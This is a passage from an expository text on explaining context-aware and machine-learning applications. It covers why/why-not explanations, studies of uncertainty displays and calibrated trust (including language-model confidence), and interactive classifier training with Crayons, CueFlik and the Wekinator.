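Several types of question take little work to answer, whatever the model. The program can display its current inputs, its inference and the other possible outputs, and it can rerun the model to answer a what-if question. To answer a question about certainty, it needs some measure of uncertainty. Laksa showed certainty as a percentage for sound and motion. For place, it showed the likely error in metres and the number of wireless access points detected. It showed no certainty for overall availability, which followed from hand-written rules.

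The answers to why, why-not and how-to questions depend more on the model. With rules, the program can list the conditions of the rule that applied, and with a decision tree it can list the tests along a path, as in the exercise detector. Naive Bayes has no such path, but taking logarithms turns its multiplication into a sum, which gives each feature a separate weight:

```
log odds of talking over music
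    = log of the initial odds
    + log (how much likelier this silence is in talking than in music)
    + log (how much likelier this pitch range is in talking than in music)
```

A positive term is evidence for talking, and a negative term is evidence for music. Take the sound clip from the earlier naive Bayes example. Suppose the classifier can also choose background noise, and that all three categories are equally likely at first. The figures for noise are invented:

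| Evidence | Talking over music | Talking over noise |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 3 times as likely: +1.10 | 4 times as likely: +1.39 |
| Range of pitches | half as likely: −0.69 | twice as likely: +0.69 |
| Total | odds of 1.5 to 1: +0.41 | odds of 8 to 1: +2.08 |

The classifier chooses talking because both totals are positive. If the owner asks why it did not choose music, the program can use the first column to explain that the pitches were evidence for music, but the silence was stronger evidence for talking. If she asks why it did not choose noise, the program can use the second column to explain that both features were evidence for talking.

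A plain why question is harder because it names no alternative, so the program has to combine the comparisons. If it averaged them, silence would get a weight of about 1.24 and pitch a weight of zero. The arithmetic would be correct but the answer misleading, because the owner would conclude that pitch had played no part, when it had counted against the alternative to music in one comparison and for it in the other.

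Laksa displayed the weights as bars for or against a category. In one example, a friend was talking but Laksa had inferred music. Only the fluctuation in pitch counted towards talking, while the volume, the periods of silence and something labelled "hidden features" counted strongly towards music. The chart showed users that these hidden features, presumably the coefficients with no everyday name, had affected the result, but not what they were.

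A naive Bayes classifier has no threshold to report in answer to a how-to question. Laksa instead showed the average readings for the category, such as the typical amount of silence in talking. A clip can differ from these averages in several ways and still count as talking.

A hidden Markov model infers a sequence of states, such as sitting and then walking, from a sequence of sensor readings. It multiplies the probability of each reading in a given state by the probability of each change of state. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so an explanation can show how much the latest reading and the previous state each contribute to the inference that the person is walking. Each new reading adds terms to the sum, so someone has to decide how many the explanation should show.

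### How people used Laksa's explanations

To study how people used these answers, Lim and Dey recruited 13 people, one of whom left after the training session. Only one participant had trained in a computer-related field. The participants went around a university campus acting out situations such as fetching a library book from a low shelf or riding an exercise bicycle. After each one, the experimenter described what the phone had done and asked them to investigate it on a tablet while thinking aloud. Each person acted out three to six of the seven scenarios, in sessions averaging two and a half hours. The sensor data came from earlier recordings, so the researchers could control what went wrong.

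In the library scenario, a co-worker's call made the phone ring loudly because Laksa had wrongly inferred that the phone's owner was in a nearby office. Two participants quickly found the mistake by looking at the inputs. Another tested the rules with a what-if question. She set the place to the library and the ringer to silent, and Laksa changed her status to "semi-available", as she expected. This suggested that the rule worked and the sensing was at fault.

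Participants who expected a particular status could ask why Laksa had not inferred it or when it would. Many asked when, although this took more work. One woman who asked when she would be semi-available got three sets of conditions to compare with her situation, while the why-not answer would have given her only the condition that mattered. She then noticed that one condition was being in the library, and took this to mean that Laksa had detected her there. Another participant disliked the "excessive use of negatives" in why-not answers, which supports one possible reason for their weaker results in 2009.

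When participants investigated a friend's availability, they mostly looked at the inputs and guessed at an explanation that fit them. One saw that his friend's phone was lying flat and guessed that the friend was napping or eating. Most participants asked nothing further unless the status seemed wrong.

The number of explanations was a problem. Explanations of availability could list up to nine reasons, but one participant wanted no more than three or four, and most participants considered only one to three features of motion or sound. Another participant grew so tired of asking about a friend that she felt she was learning less about him as she went on, and she began to doubt what she had already read.

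Some people also fixed on one cause and ignored the rest. One man decided that his friend was unavailable because the friend was at the office, although the rule also required talking. He kept looking for evidence for his belief and needed the experimenter's help to find the real problem. Lim and colleagues had suspected this kind of mistake in their 2009 experiments, and here the researchers observed it directly.

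The explanations changed whom people blamed for the call in the library. At first, four participants were annoyed with Laksa and two blamed themselves for not silencing the phone. Two later blamed the co-worker, who they thought should have seen where they were. Once they saw the wrong status, they all blamed Laksa. Laksa's explanation was that the library and the office were too close together for its location sensing to tell apart. Three participants then forgave it because they understood the difficulty, but two judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected indoor location to be as precise as satellite navigation outdoors. An accurate explanation could therefore raise or lower people's opinion of the system, depending on what they already believed about the technology.

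Lim and Dey recommended starting with a short explanation and giving more detail on request. They also proposed guiding people through the questions, with no more than three types available at a time. A user would first see what the application had inferred and how certain it was, and could then ask why, inspect the inputs or look at the other possible outputs. She would reach the why-not and how-to questions only after that.

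Lim and Dey also wanted designers to reuse simple pictures. Laksa's map showed the phone's estimated location as one circle and a named place as another. By checking whether the circles overlapped, users could see why the phone was in one place, why it was not in another, and what would have to change. Motion and sound have no equally simple picture. Finally, Lim and Dey suggested showing worked examples of how to find a fault, and supplying facts about the world that the application did not need for its reasoning.

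Lim and Dey's proposed changes are sensible responses to the difficulties they observed, but they had not tested whether the changes would help people understand Laksa. Their study had few participants and did not compare designs, and they called its results suggestive. It also provides little evidence of how often people would open the explanations on their own, since the experimenter had asked participants to investigate.

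### Do scenarios overstate demand?

Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, found little demand for explanations of systems already in everyday use. They chose systems in which a mistake does not matter much, such as Google's search suggestions and the playlist feature in iTunes. In interviews with 21 people, they found that a system could make sense to its users without an explanation, and that people tended to think reading one would not be worth it. Fourteen people then kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

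Scenarios probably produce higher figures than this, because they direct people's attention to an application they might otherwise ignore and often describe a fault in it. People can also say they want an explanation without having to stop work to read it. Even people who receive explanations may not read them carefully. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time many participants in an online study spent on the explanations that came with a system's advice.

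The 7% figure is also easy to misread because it is an average over all the diary entries. If something puzzling happened in one entry out of ten, and people wanted an explanation in seven out of ten of those cases and no others, the overall figure would still be 7%, even though people usually wanted an explanation when something puzzled them. The phone's owner would have no questions on most days but would certainly have one after missing the call from her son's school. Bunt's research group at the University of Manitoba concluded on its project page, *Explanation Interfaces in Intelligent Interactive Systems*, that the usefulness of explanations depends heavily on the context and the user.

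Diaries may also understate demand, since people seldom ask for something they have never seen. Showing them a list of possible questions can change what they want, depending on when they see it. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) compares two focus groups, 18 interviews and a survey of 188 people, all about personnel software at a German consulting company. People reported more needs, and more varied ones, when the researchers introduced a list of categories later. The survey collected the most needs, but many were repeats, while interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs for the time spent.

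Researchers can also look for questions they did not prompt. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) describes how to derive requirements for explanations from app reviews. Using reviews avoids the need to invent a situation, although the people who write them are unlikely to be typical users. Scenario studies such as Lim and Dey's remain good evidence of what people ask once they want to know something, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

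### The question bank for explainable AI

Lim and Dey's list later became a starting point for research on explainable AI, which develops ways to help people understand the results of machine learning. Liao and colleagues at IBM wanted to connect the field's many techniques with the questions users ask. They took four question types directly from Lim and Dey's work (how, why, why not and what if) and matched them with techniques for answering them.

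This showed that some techniques answered two further questions. "How to be that" asks what change, often the smallest possible, would make the system give a different result. "How to still be this" asks how much could change without affecting the result. For the person wearing the exercise detector, whose temperature was normal and whose pace was 3 km/h, one answer to the second question would be that she could speed up to 5 km/h and still count as not exercising. Liao and colleagues added questions about input, output and performance, making nine categories, then wrote sample questions for each and called the result a question bank.

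In Laksa, "input" meant the current readings, whereas in the question bank it means the data used to train the model. This addition is important for a learned system. The phone's owner might want to know whether the samples of talking included any radio programmes, and she could not have found out by asking any of Laksa's questions.

Liao and colleagues used the bank in interviews with 20 people who worked on the design of IBM's AI products. The interviews yielded 170 questions that users might ask, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that would not apply to AI products in general. The remaining 24 included questions about how a system changes over time, what its terms mean and what other people have experienced with it. Laksa's descriptions had already covered the question about terms.

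Questions about why a system produced a particular result came up for every product and often ranked at the top. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Designers doubted that users could interpret an accuracy figure or decide what to do with it. What-if and how-to-be questions did not rank high either, and made up only three of the questions collected. Designers did see possible uses for them once they considered them. One complained that a well-known technique could attribute a poor sales forecast to a pair of trousers' boot cut, but could not show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

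These rankings come from designers' accounts of what users want, whereas Lim and Dey questioned potential users themselves. The question bank is therefore less direct evidence of demand, although it covers a broader range of techniques. All the designers worked for one company, mostly on products for analysis and decision support, where people may need explanations more than they do for a playlist. Liao and colleagues acknowledged these limits and encouraged others to revise the bank.

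In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a procedure for product teams. A team collects users' questions and uses them to choose techniques, design the interface and evaluate it. The researchers demonstrated the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

Later work also starts from questions. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collects users' questions to help developers decide what a robot should record. This addresses the problem of missing records that Bellotti and Edwards raised in 2001.

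*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational system that matches questions with explanations. It stores what each kind of explanation can and cannot show. When a user types a question about the explanation on the screen, a language model works out what she wants to know and whether that explanation can answer it. If it can't, the system provides one that can. Separate tools calculate the explanations, so the language model does not have to invent the reasons. Such a system might have helped the woman who mistook Laksa's conditions for a report of where she was, but only if she had asked a question that revealed the misunderstanding.

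## Explaining applications that are uncertain or wrong

A certainty figure, such as Laksa's 56% for talking, shows the user that the inference may be wrong, which a why explanation does not. A developer might worry that showing uncertainty will discourage people from using the application. From 2004 onwards, several experiments tested what people do when an application displays its certainty.

The results are easy to misread because researchers have used the word "trust" for different reactions. The phone's owner may like her phone, meaning she enjoys using it and would recommend it. She may trust it, meaning she believes its inferences are usually right. She may also rely on it, by walking into a concert without checking the ringer. She could like a phone she always double-checks or, when she has no time to check, rely on one she distrusts. Reliance is desirable only when it is selective,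 meaning she leaves the phone alone when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

### A memory aid and a phone that sets its own ringer

Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele (2004), in *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications*, imagined a memory aid that reminds people what to pack. They replaced the objects with numbers because people differ in how much they mind forgetting a phone or a towel. Twenty-four students saw ten numbers between 1 and 20 for 0.2, 0.8 or 3.2 seconds, then ticked the ones they remembered. The computer gave them a tip by marking some numbers in red. It marked each correct number with a probability of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, and each wrong number with a probability of 0.4, 0.25 or 0.1. The worst tips so contained about six correct numbers and four wrong ones, and the best contained about nine correct numbers and one wrong one.

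Half the students earned two points for a correct tick and lost one for a wrong tick, while the other half earned one and lost two. A student in the second group who did not remember a marked number could expect to gain p − 2(1 − p) points by ticking it, where p is the quality of the tip. This is 0.7 points for a good tip, 0.25 for a medium one and −0.2 for a poor one, so it helps to know the quality of the tip. In the first group, the expected gain is positive at all three levels.

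Students ticked more correct numbers when the screen displayed the quality of the tip, especially when the tip was good and the numbers had appeared only briefly. The benefit was larger in the group that lost two points for a mistake, as would be expected from the scoring. The display had no overall effect on the number of wrong ticks. In a second experiment, ten people packed numbered sensors into a cardboard box while the computer inferred which of five sets they were packing. The display again increased the number of correct choices without significantly changing the number of wrong ones.

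Both experiments measured performance, which is a better test of a display than asking whether people like it. But the quality of the tips stayed the same throughout a block of trials when the screen displayed it, and changed at random in the block without the display. Students could therefore have learned from experience how good the tips were in the blocks with the display, and some of the benefit may have come from this consistency.

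In their 2005 study, Antifakos and colleagues examined a phone that chooses its own ringer setting. Fourteen students watched five-second videos of 30 everyday situations, such as riding a tram or attending a lecture, and rated whether they would check the setting the phone had chosen. They saw each situation with the phone's simulated confidence at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with and without a bar that displayed the level. After each rating, a message showed the chosen setting, which the researchers had altered from people's stated preferences according to the confidence level.

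The bar made people less inclined to check at 0.7 and 0.9, but not at 0.5. Antifakos and colleagues inferred that people assume a confidence above 0.5 when none is displayed, and concluded that displaying confidence increases trust. This conclusion depends on the three levels they chose, two of which were apparently higher than people had assumed, so the bar was reassuring on average. If the displayed confidence had usually been about 0.5, the bar might have led to more checking, and the study would have seemed to show that displaying confidence reduces trust. The more useful finding is that people adjusted their checking to the displayed confidence. The students were also only stating an intention, since checking took no effort and nobody missed a call.

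### Coloured forms and rings on a map

Rukzio, Hamard and colleagues (2006), in *Visualization of Uncertainty in Context Aware Mobile Applications*, got a less favourable result with a phone program that fills in web forms. Eighteen students each checked 20 forms containing their own name, address and other details. In 11 of the forms, the program coloured each field green, yellow or red to show how likely it was to be correct. Participants picked up the phone, looked for wrong entries and turned it face down when they finished, which let the researchers time them precisely.

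| Wrong fields in the form | Without colours | With colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.19 seconds, no mistakes | 5.30 to 5.83 seconds, no mistakes |
| One | 5.66 seconds, mistakes in 2% of forms | 5.83 seconds, mistakes in 2% |
| Two | 6.26 seconds, mistakes in 11% | 6.70 seconds, mistakes in 12% |

Rukzio and colleagues concluded that people were slightly slower and made slightly more mistakes with the colours, but found no significant differences in time. The extra mistakes all came from one form, which had one wrong field in red and another in green. Participants made six mistakes in 18 attempts at this form, sometimes because they spotted the red error and missed the green one. In the other coloured forms with two errors, they made seven mistakes in 90 attempts (8%), a lower rate than without colours. A warning in one place may have made people less careful elsewhere, but a single form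 is weak evidence for this.

The colours were also a poor guide. The researchers had told participants that a red field was probably wrong, yet only five of the 18 red fields across the 11 coloured forms were wrong. The figure for yellow fields was the same, while five of the 41 green fields were wrong. All 18 participants said they had paid no attention to the colours, and only five preferred to have them. Participants in a later study of a music recommender also ignored certainty information. Ignoring the colours on the form was sensible, because people know their own address and can check a short form in six seconds. The students using the memory aid had no such knowledge.

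People looking for an unfamiliar place are in a similar position to those students. In *An Exploration of Location Error Estimation* (2007), Dearman, Varshavsky and colleagues sent 32 people around the University of Toronto in winter to find four posters. They had 15 minutes to find each poster, and whoever found it fastest won $25. A handheld device estimated each poster's position from mobile phone signals. The estimates were typically off by 43 and 111 metres for two of the posters, and by 228 and 248 metres for the other two.

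Each person used one of four displays. The simplest showed the estimated position as a dot. The second showed a ring with a radius of 467 metres, which had a 95% chance of containing the poster. The third let people shrink this ring by accepting a lower chance that it contained the poster. The last showed a ring whose radius was the actual error of the estimate at that moment.

People with the actual-error ring found the posters significantly faster than those with the adjustable ring. Everyone with the actual-error ring found the two posters with good estimates. Of the 16 people with the fixed or adjustable ring, 12 found one of these posters and 10 found the other. Everyone with an adjustable ring shrank it because they could not search such a large area in 15 minutes, but the device gave them no information about when they could safely do so. For one of the posters with poor estimates,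 the smaller ring contained the poster only 43% of the time.

Dearman and colleagues concluded that revealing the error had a significant benefit, but reported no significant advantage of any ring over the plain dot. From their totals, all eight people with the dot must have found the first well-located poster and six the second, which is better than the groups with the fixed and adjustable rings did. The best display also depended on the researchers' knowledge of where the posters were, which a real device would not have. They designed two methods of estimating the error from the signals, with a typical inaccuracy of up to 50 metres, but did not test them with users.

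### Appropriate behaviour and low certainty

These studies added a certainty display to an application that otherwise explained little. Lim and Dey suspected that fuller explanations could do harm if they revealed how unsure an application was. In 2011 they published a large controlled experiment on this, separate from their study of Laksa. It compared people's understanding and impressions of a location-aware application and a sound-aware one, with and without explanations. The applications differed in how certain they were and in whether they behaved appropriately.

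Explanations improved people's impressions of applications with high certainty but harmed impressions of applications that behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, later described the result in terms of trust: displaying low uncertainty can raise trust, and displaying high uncertainty lowers it even when the system behaves correctly.

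Suppose the woman's phone goes quiet during a real meeting. The phone did the right thing, but an explanation would show her that it had detected talking with only 56% certainty and could easily have been wrong. The explanation is accurate, yet it makes the phone look worse. A company that judged explanations by customer satisfaction would have a reason to remove this one, or to display it only when the certainty is high.

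Lim and Dey's result contradicts the hope that explanations will always improve people's opinion of a system. But it concerns impressions, which combine liking with trust. It doesn't show that people who saw the low figure would make worse decisions about when to rely on the application.

### When a loss of trust is a good result

Whether this loss of trust is good depends on what people do next. Suppose the phone silences itself 100 times, 80 times with 90% confidence and 20 times with 55% confidence, and both figures are accurate. It will be right about 72 times in the first group and 11 times in the second, and wrong about 17 times in all. An owner who never checks will have the wrong setting all 17 times. If she checks only when the confidence is 55%, she will catch about nine of the mistakes with 20 checks, so the phone is more useful to her even though she trusts it less than someone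 who never sees the figures.

If the low figures led her to turn the feature off, she would be worse off, because she would lose 83 correct decisions to avoid 17 wrong ones. If she started checking every time instead, the 80 extra checks would catch only eight more mistakes. In both cases she would also be doubting inferences she had good reason to trust. Antifakos and colleagues borrowed the term "calibration" from Muir's research on industrial automation. Muir argued that people use a machine best when their trust matches its actual reliability, and used "calibration" to mean adjusting trust to achieve that match.

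A loss of trust is also harmful if the displayed figure is too low. If the phone is right 95% of the time when it displays 56%, its owner will waste effort checking it. An accurate figure can also mislead her if she misunderstands what it measures. A phone may have good reason to switch to silent if it detects talking with 56% confidence and the calendar also shows a meeting, but an owner who sees only the 56% will think the decision was almost as likely to be wrong as right.

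She also needs a better alternative to following the phone. With three kinds of sound to choose from, 56% is well above the one in three she would get by guessing. If she isn't in the room and can't check, following the phone is still her best choice. An application can make information about its uncertainty more useful by asking for confirmation when it is unsure, as Bellotti and Edwards had proposed, because the owner then learns of the uncertainty while she can still act on it.

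Wang and colleagues tested another approach, intended for people who find uncertainty hard to tolerate. Their explanations showed how much each input had raised or lowered a prediction, such as a quality score for a wine. When a measurement was unreliable, one version showed the range of contributions it could have made. Another reduced the contribution of the unreliable input and shifted some of the weight to the others. For example, when the alcohol reading was uncertain by one percentage point, its contribution to the score fell from +2.5 to +1.3. Users could switch back to the original explanation.

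Displaying the range helped people understand the system, but it took them longer and did not improve their decisions. Reducing the contribution improved decisions, confidence and trust. In simulations, it also made explanations agree better with the model on average across the values that an uncertain reading might really have had. However, it makes individual explanations somewhat less sound. If the model still gives alcohol its full weight, an explanation that shows +1.3 misstates how the model reached this score. Wang and colleagues also tried retraining the model to depend less on uncertain inputs, which avoids this problem because the model changes along with its explanation.

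### Confidence expressed by language models

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they usually answer in fluent, assured prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in such answers with confidence calculated from the models. The models' confidence matched the accuracy of the answers much better, while people generally overestimated it. This suggests displaying the model's confidence as a remedy.

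Explaining uncertainty well is harder than it looks. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model that was old by then. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or red highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. People could also follow links or search the web before deciding.

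None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it, but the differences were not significant. However, people who saw highlighted words agreed with the model more often (73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4%). People who saw the diagram were less confident in their own answers, yet they followed fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking, although the model had produced the scores itself and such estimates are often overconfident. Confidence in the model's answers was about the same in all four groups, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed these effects.

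Expressing doubt doesn't always reduce trust, either. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Xu and colleagues found that medium levels of uncertainty increased it. A moderate hedge may make a system seem honest or careful, even if the hedged answers are no more likely to be wrong than the others.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person who cannot see the AI's board tells it which piece to place. An instruction such as "the pink piece" might fit several pieces, and the AI often repeated the vague description instead of asking which piece the person meant. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move.

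With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and expressed doubt in messages about moves they knew were wrong. People then accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones, which is the selective reliance that a certainty display is supposed to produce.

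The AI could not have placed those hedges itself. In another condition, Poelitz and colleagues put them where the model's estimate of its uncertainty was high. This estimate predicted mistakes only weakly. Given one wrong move and one right move, it was higher for the wrong one only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. People still deferred to these hedges, but their decisions did not improve, and the hedges could do more harm than good. In the successful version, as with Dearman and colleagues' best ring, the researchers supplied the correct answer. The precise descriptions worked without this. A person who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI has placed a pink star can see the mistake without knowing how sure the AI was.

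## Teaching classifiers by example with Crayons, CueFlik and the Wekinator

If the phone shows its owner that it detected talking with only 56% confidence, she can override it. But this doesn't change the classifier, which may silence the phone again the next time her radio is on. To change it, she could supply recordings of the radio labeled as something other than conversation. In interactive machine learning, people teach a classifier this way in quick cycles, giving it examples, checking what the retrained version does, and correcting it with more examples. Crayons, CueFlik and the Wekinator applied this method to camera images, web searches and musical gestures. Their developers studied how well it worked for people with little or no knowledge of the algorithms.

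### The loop

The usual way of building a classifier is much slower. In 1998, the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and his collaborators began working with biochemists to group proteins by structure. The machine-learning experts computed a grouping, the biochemists criticised it at a meeting, and the experts adjusted the algorithm and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. Frustrated by the slow process, Caruana and colleagues developed algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

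*Interactive machine learning* (2001) used the term for tools that let people who know a subject build a classifier themselves, instead of only preparing the data, as they normally would. Fails and Olsen, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, gave their 2003 paper the same title. It described a loop of training, viewing and correcting, contrasted this loop with classical machine learning, and introduced Crayons as an example.

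### Painting pixels in Crayons

Crayons was for interface designers who wanted a camera to track something, such as a hand or a laser pointer's spot. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen assumed that these designers could use simple programming tools but knew nothing about image processing or machine learning.

In Crayons, a designer loads sample pictures and creates a "crayon" for each category, such as skin and background. She paints a few strokes with each crayon, and Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels. It then shows how the classifier labels every pixel in a transparent layer over the picture. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labeled much of a hand as background. After the designer painted more skin, the next version found most of the hand but also labeled some of the background as skin. A third round of painting corrected this.

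Fails and Olsen wanted each new classifier to be ready within one to three seconds, because a designer who had to wait minutes would lose track of what she was doing. This was difficult with the computers of 2003 because designers typically painted about 100,000 pixels, and each pixel had about 175 features describing its own colour and the colours of the squares around it. The finished classifier also had to process a whole image in under a quarter of a second to keep up with a moving hand.

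These limits ruled out most algorithms. Neural networks took far too long to train, as did boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Nearest neighbours needs almost no training, but it compares each new pixel with the stored examples, so it gets slower as the designer paints more. It also gives irrelevant features as much influence as relevant ones.

Decision trees avoided both problems. Only 3 to 15 of the features were likely to matter for any one task, and a decision tree discards the rest as it grows. The slow part is choosing the threshold for each test. Crayons saved time by considering only the middle 20% of each feature's values. This guarantees that every test divides the examples fairly evenly, which keeps the tree shallow. If every test divided 100,000 examples exactly in half, a tree about 17 tests deep could separate them all.

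Fails and Olsen acknowledged that this shortcut made the classifier learn less well, but they thought designers would make up for it by correcting mistakes faster. Classical machine learning methods are designed to get the most out of scarce examples, which can take days. A Crayons user can produce thousands of examples with a few strokes, so her time matters more than the quality of any one version of the classifier.

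Five people with brief training used Crayons for four tasks that Fails and Olsen had solved by programming. They continued until the classifier agreed with the researchers' labels on 98% of the pixels.

| Object to find | Fastest | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3 min 28 s | 7 min 0 s | 5 min 20 s |
| Paper cards | 1 min 25 s | 3 min 35 s | 2 min 30 s |
| Robot car | 27 s | 1 min 28 s | 1 min 2 s |
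| Laser spot | 11 s | 1 min 56 s | 39 s |

Fails and Olsen estimated that Crayons was at least a thousand times faster than programming by hand, but they based this on their own experience of such projects and did not time any programmers. The 98% target was also lenient for small objects. A laser spot normally covers much less than 2% of a picture, so a classifier could meet the target by labelling every pixel as background. The times for skin are more convincing because a hand fills much more of the image.

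People who painted a little and then looked at the result finished sooner than those who painted a lot between rounds or tried to guess what the algorithm needed. Crayons did not suggest which pixels to paint next or when to stop. A later thesis from the same university, *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, tested seven ways of suggesting pixels, along with an estimate of accuracy to show users when to stop.

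### How CueFlik learned a kind of similarity

The pixels in Crayons were easy to label because anyone can see where a hand is, but the categories in CueFlik were vaguer. *CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) lets people re-rank web image search results by appearance. Someone who searches for "mountain" and wants scenery, not film posters, drags in several pictures she likes and some she wants to reject. CueFlik learns a rule from these examples and uses it to sort up to 1,000 results. She can save the rule and apply it to a later search for "water".

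The rule is a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it depends on a measure of the distance between two pictures. Two photographs can be alike in colour but different in shape, and CueFlik's developers could not know in advance which kind of similarity a user would have in mind. They therefore programmed several distance measures, based on hue, saturation, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture, and had CueFlik learn how much weight to give each one.

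Suppose, with invented numbers, that two yellow pictures have a hue distance of 0.1 and a shape distance of 0.9, while a yellow and a blue picture have a hue distance of 0.9 and a shape distance of 0.1. If both weights are 1, each pair is 1.0 apart. If the user accepts yellow pictures of all shapes and rejects blue ones, CueFlik might give hue a weight of 2 and shape a weight of 0.1. The two yellow pictures are then 0.29 apart, and the yellow and blue pictures are 1.81 apart.

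To find the weights, CueFlik minimises this quantity, in which D is the weighted distance between two examples:

```
  sum of D(i, j) over all pairs of accepted examples
+ sum of D(i, j) over all pairs of rejected examples
+ sum over every example i of
      ln( sum over every example j of e^(−D(i, j)) )
```

The first two lines are small when examples with the same label are close together. The last line is small when all examples are far apart, because e^(−D) shrinks as the distance grows. The best compromise gives large weights to properties that differ between accepted and rejected pictures but vary little within each group. The function has a single lowest point, which standard methods find quickly.

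CueFlik then scores each search result by its distance from the nearest accepted and the nearest rejected example:

```
score = 1 − (distance to nearest accepted)
            / (distance to nearest accepted + distance to nearest rejected)
```

A picture at a distance of 1 from an accepted example and 3 from a rejected one scores 0.75, while a picture equally far from both scores 0.5.

### Which pictures to show

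People judged a rule by the pictures it ranked, so the choice of which pictures to show was CueFlik's only explanation of what it had learned. Fogarty and colleagues tested several choices with 12 people, half of whom seldom searched for images. Each person got a sheet of ten target pictures, such as product photographs of stereos, and had two and a half minutes to train a rule to rank such pictures highly. CueFlik left the targets out of the results and used them to measure the rule's quality.

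Some versions of CueFlik showed the entire ranking, while others showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. People who saw only the best and worst matches made significantly better rules in less time and with fewer examples. Fogarty and colleagues thought the full ranking drew attention to doubtful pictures in the middle. People kept labelling these to fix small inconsistencies, and CueFlik may have begun to learn irrelevant details from them.

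Some versions also included pictures chosen by active learning, a technique that selects the examples whose labels should be most informative for the algorithm, often those with the least certain classifications. These pictures had no significant effect on the quality of people's rules. Examples chosen this way may be hard for people to judge.

The best and worst matches also have a weakness, because they closely resemble pictures the user has already labelled. In *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) summarised a second experiment, with twenty participants, that replaced these matches with varied samples of the pictures CueFlik would accept and those it would reject. The targets' final average rank was 178 out of about 1,000 with the varied samples, compared with 223 with the best and worst matches.

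One version of CueFlik grouped each sampled picture with six similar ones. The researchers hoped this would help people see what the pictures had in common, since CueFlik used measures such as edge histograms rather than everyday descriptions such as "fuzzy". But people who saw the similar pictures made worse rules, probably because the pictures they saw were less varied.

People also failed to notice when they should stop giving examples. With the varied samples, the targets reached an average rank of 128 before further examples pushed them back to 178. With the best and worst matches, they slipped from 149 to 223. One participant found it "weird" that CueFlik started well and then got worse. The samples showed how the current rule behaved but not whether it was better than the previous one.

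Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010), in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, therefore let people return to earlier versions of their rules. They questioned the assumption that a person's only job is to label objects for the algorithm, since people can also try a label, see its effect and take it back. Participants undid or revised their work in 68% of the tasks that allowed it, and one compared working without this option to typing without a backspace key. With the option, participants made better rules in the same amount of time.

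A graph of each version's estimated accuracy was less successful, leading people to spend more time and take more actions without improving their rules. Some treated the graph as a score to maximise, including one who "wanted the graph to go up" and paid less attention to the pictures. The estimate came from the user's own training examples, so it could rise while the rule got worse at finding what the user wanted.

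### How musicians judged their models

Musicians gave even clearer evidence that measured accuracy is a poor guide. The Wekinator is a program that learns to turn gestures into sound. A musician records a gesture with a sensor or webcam, specifies the sound or label to go with it, and repeats this for other gestures. Training usually takes a few seconds at most, and then she moves and hears how the model responds.

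*Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) reports three studies of Wekinator users. Seven composers met for three hours a week over ten weeks and mostly used the Wekinator to build new instruments. Twenty-one students each built two performance systems for a course. A professional cellist worked with the researchers to build eight classifiers for a bow with sensors. The classifiers recognised properties such as the bow's direction, speed and position.

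Users could test a model by playing it or by running cross-validation, the method Tullio and colleagues had used for the door display, and they mostly played it. The students played a model 4.8 times per task on average and ran cross-validation 1.0 times. The cellist's figures were 5.4 and 1.8, though the study required her to try every version. The composers never used cross-validation.

By playing, users could judge qualities that a single percentage leaves out:

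- They cared which mistakes a model made. The cellist minded less about errors that a human cellist might also make, and performers did not care how a model responded to gestures they would never use on stage.
- The cellist wanted a label to change cleanly as the bow moved from one end to the middle. It mattered less exactly where it changed.
- She also wanted the model to be confident. When it gave the right label but also considered wrong ones fairly likely, she told it, "Come on, be more sure than that!"
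- The composers valued complexity and surprise. They trained a model on a few gestures and sounds, then explored what it did in between, hoping for sounds they had not imagined.

The last of these hardly applies to a phone, since its owner does not want the ringer to surprise her, but the others do apply. She might tolerate a phone that sometimes rings in a meeting but not one that misses calls from her son's school, and an accuracy figure would count both mistakes equally.

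Fiebrink and colleagues also compared the cellist's ratings of her models with the models' cross-validation accuracy. The cellist had made at least three versions of six of the eight classifiers, enough to calculate a correlation for each of the six. A correlation of +1 would mean that her ratings rose in step with accuracy, and −1 that they fell as accuracy rose.

| Classifier | Correlation |
|---|---|
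| Articulation | +0.93 |
| Speed | +0.65 |
| Vertical position | −0.44 |
| On or off the string | −0.50 |
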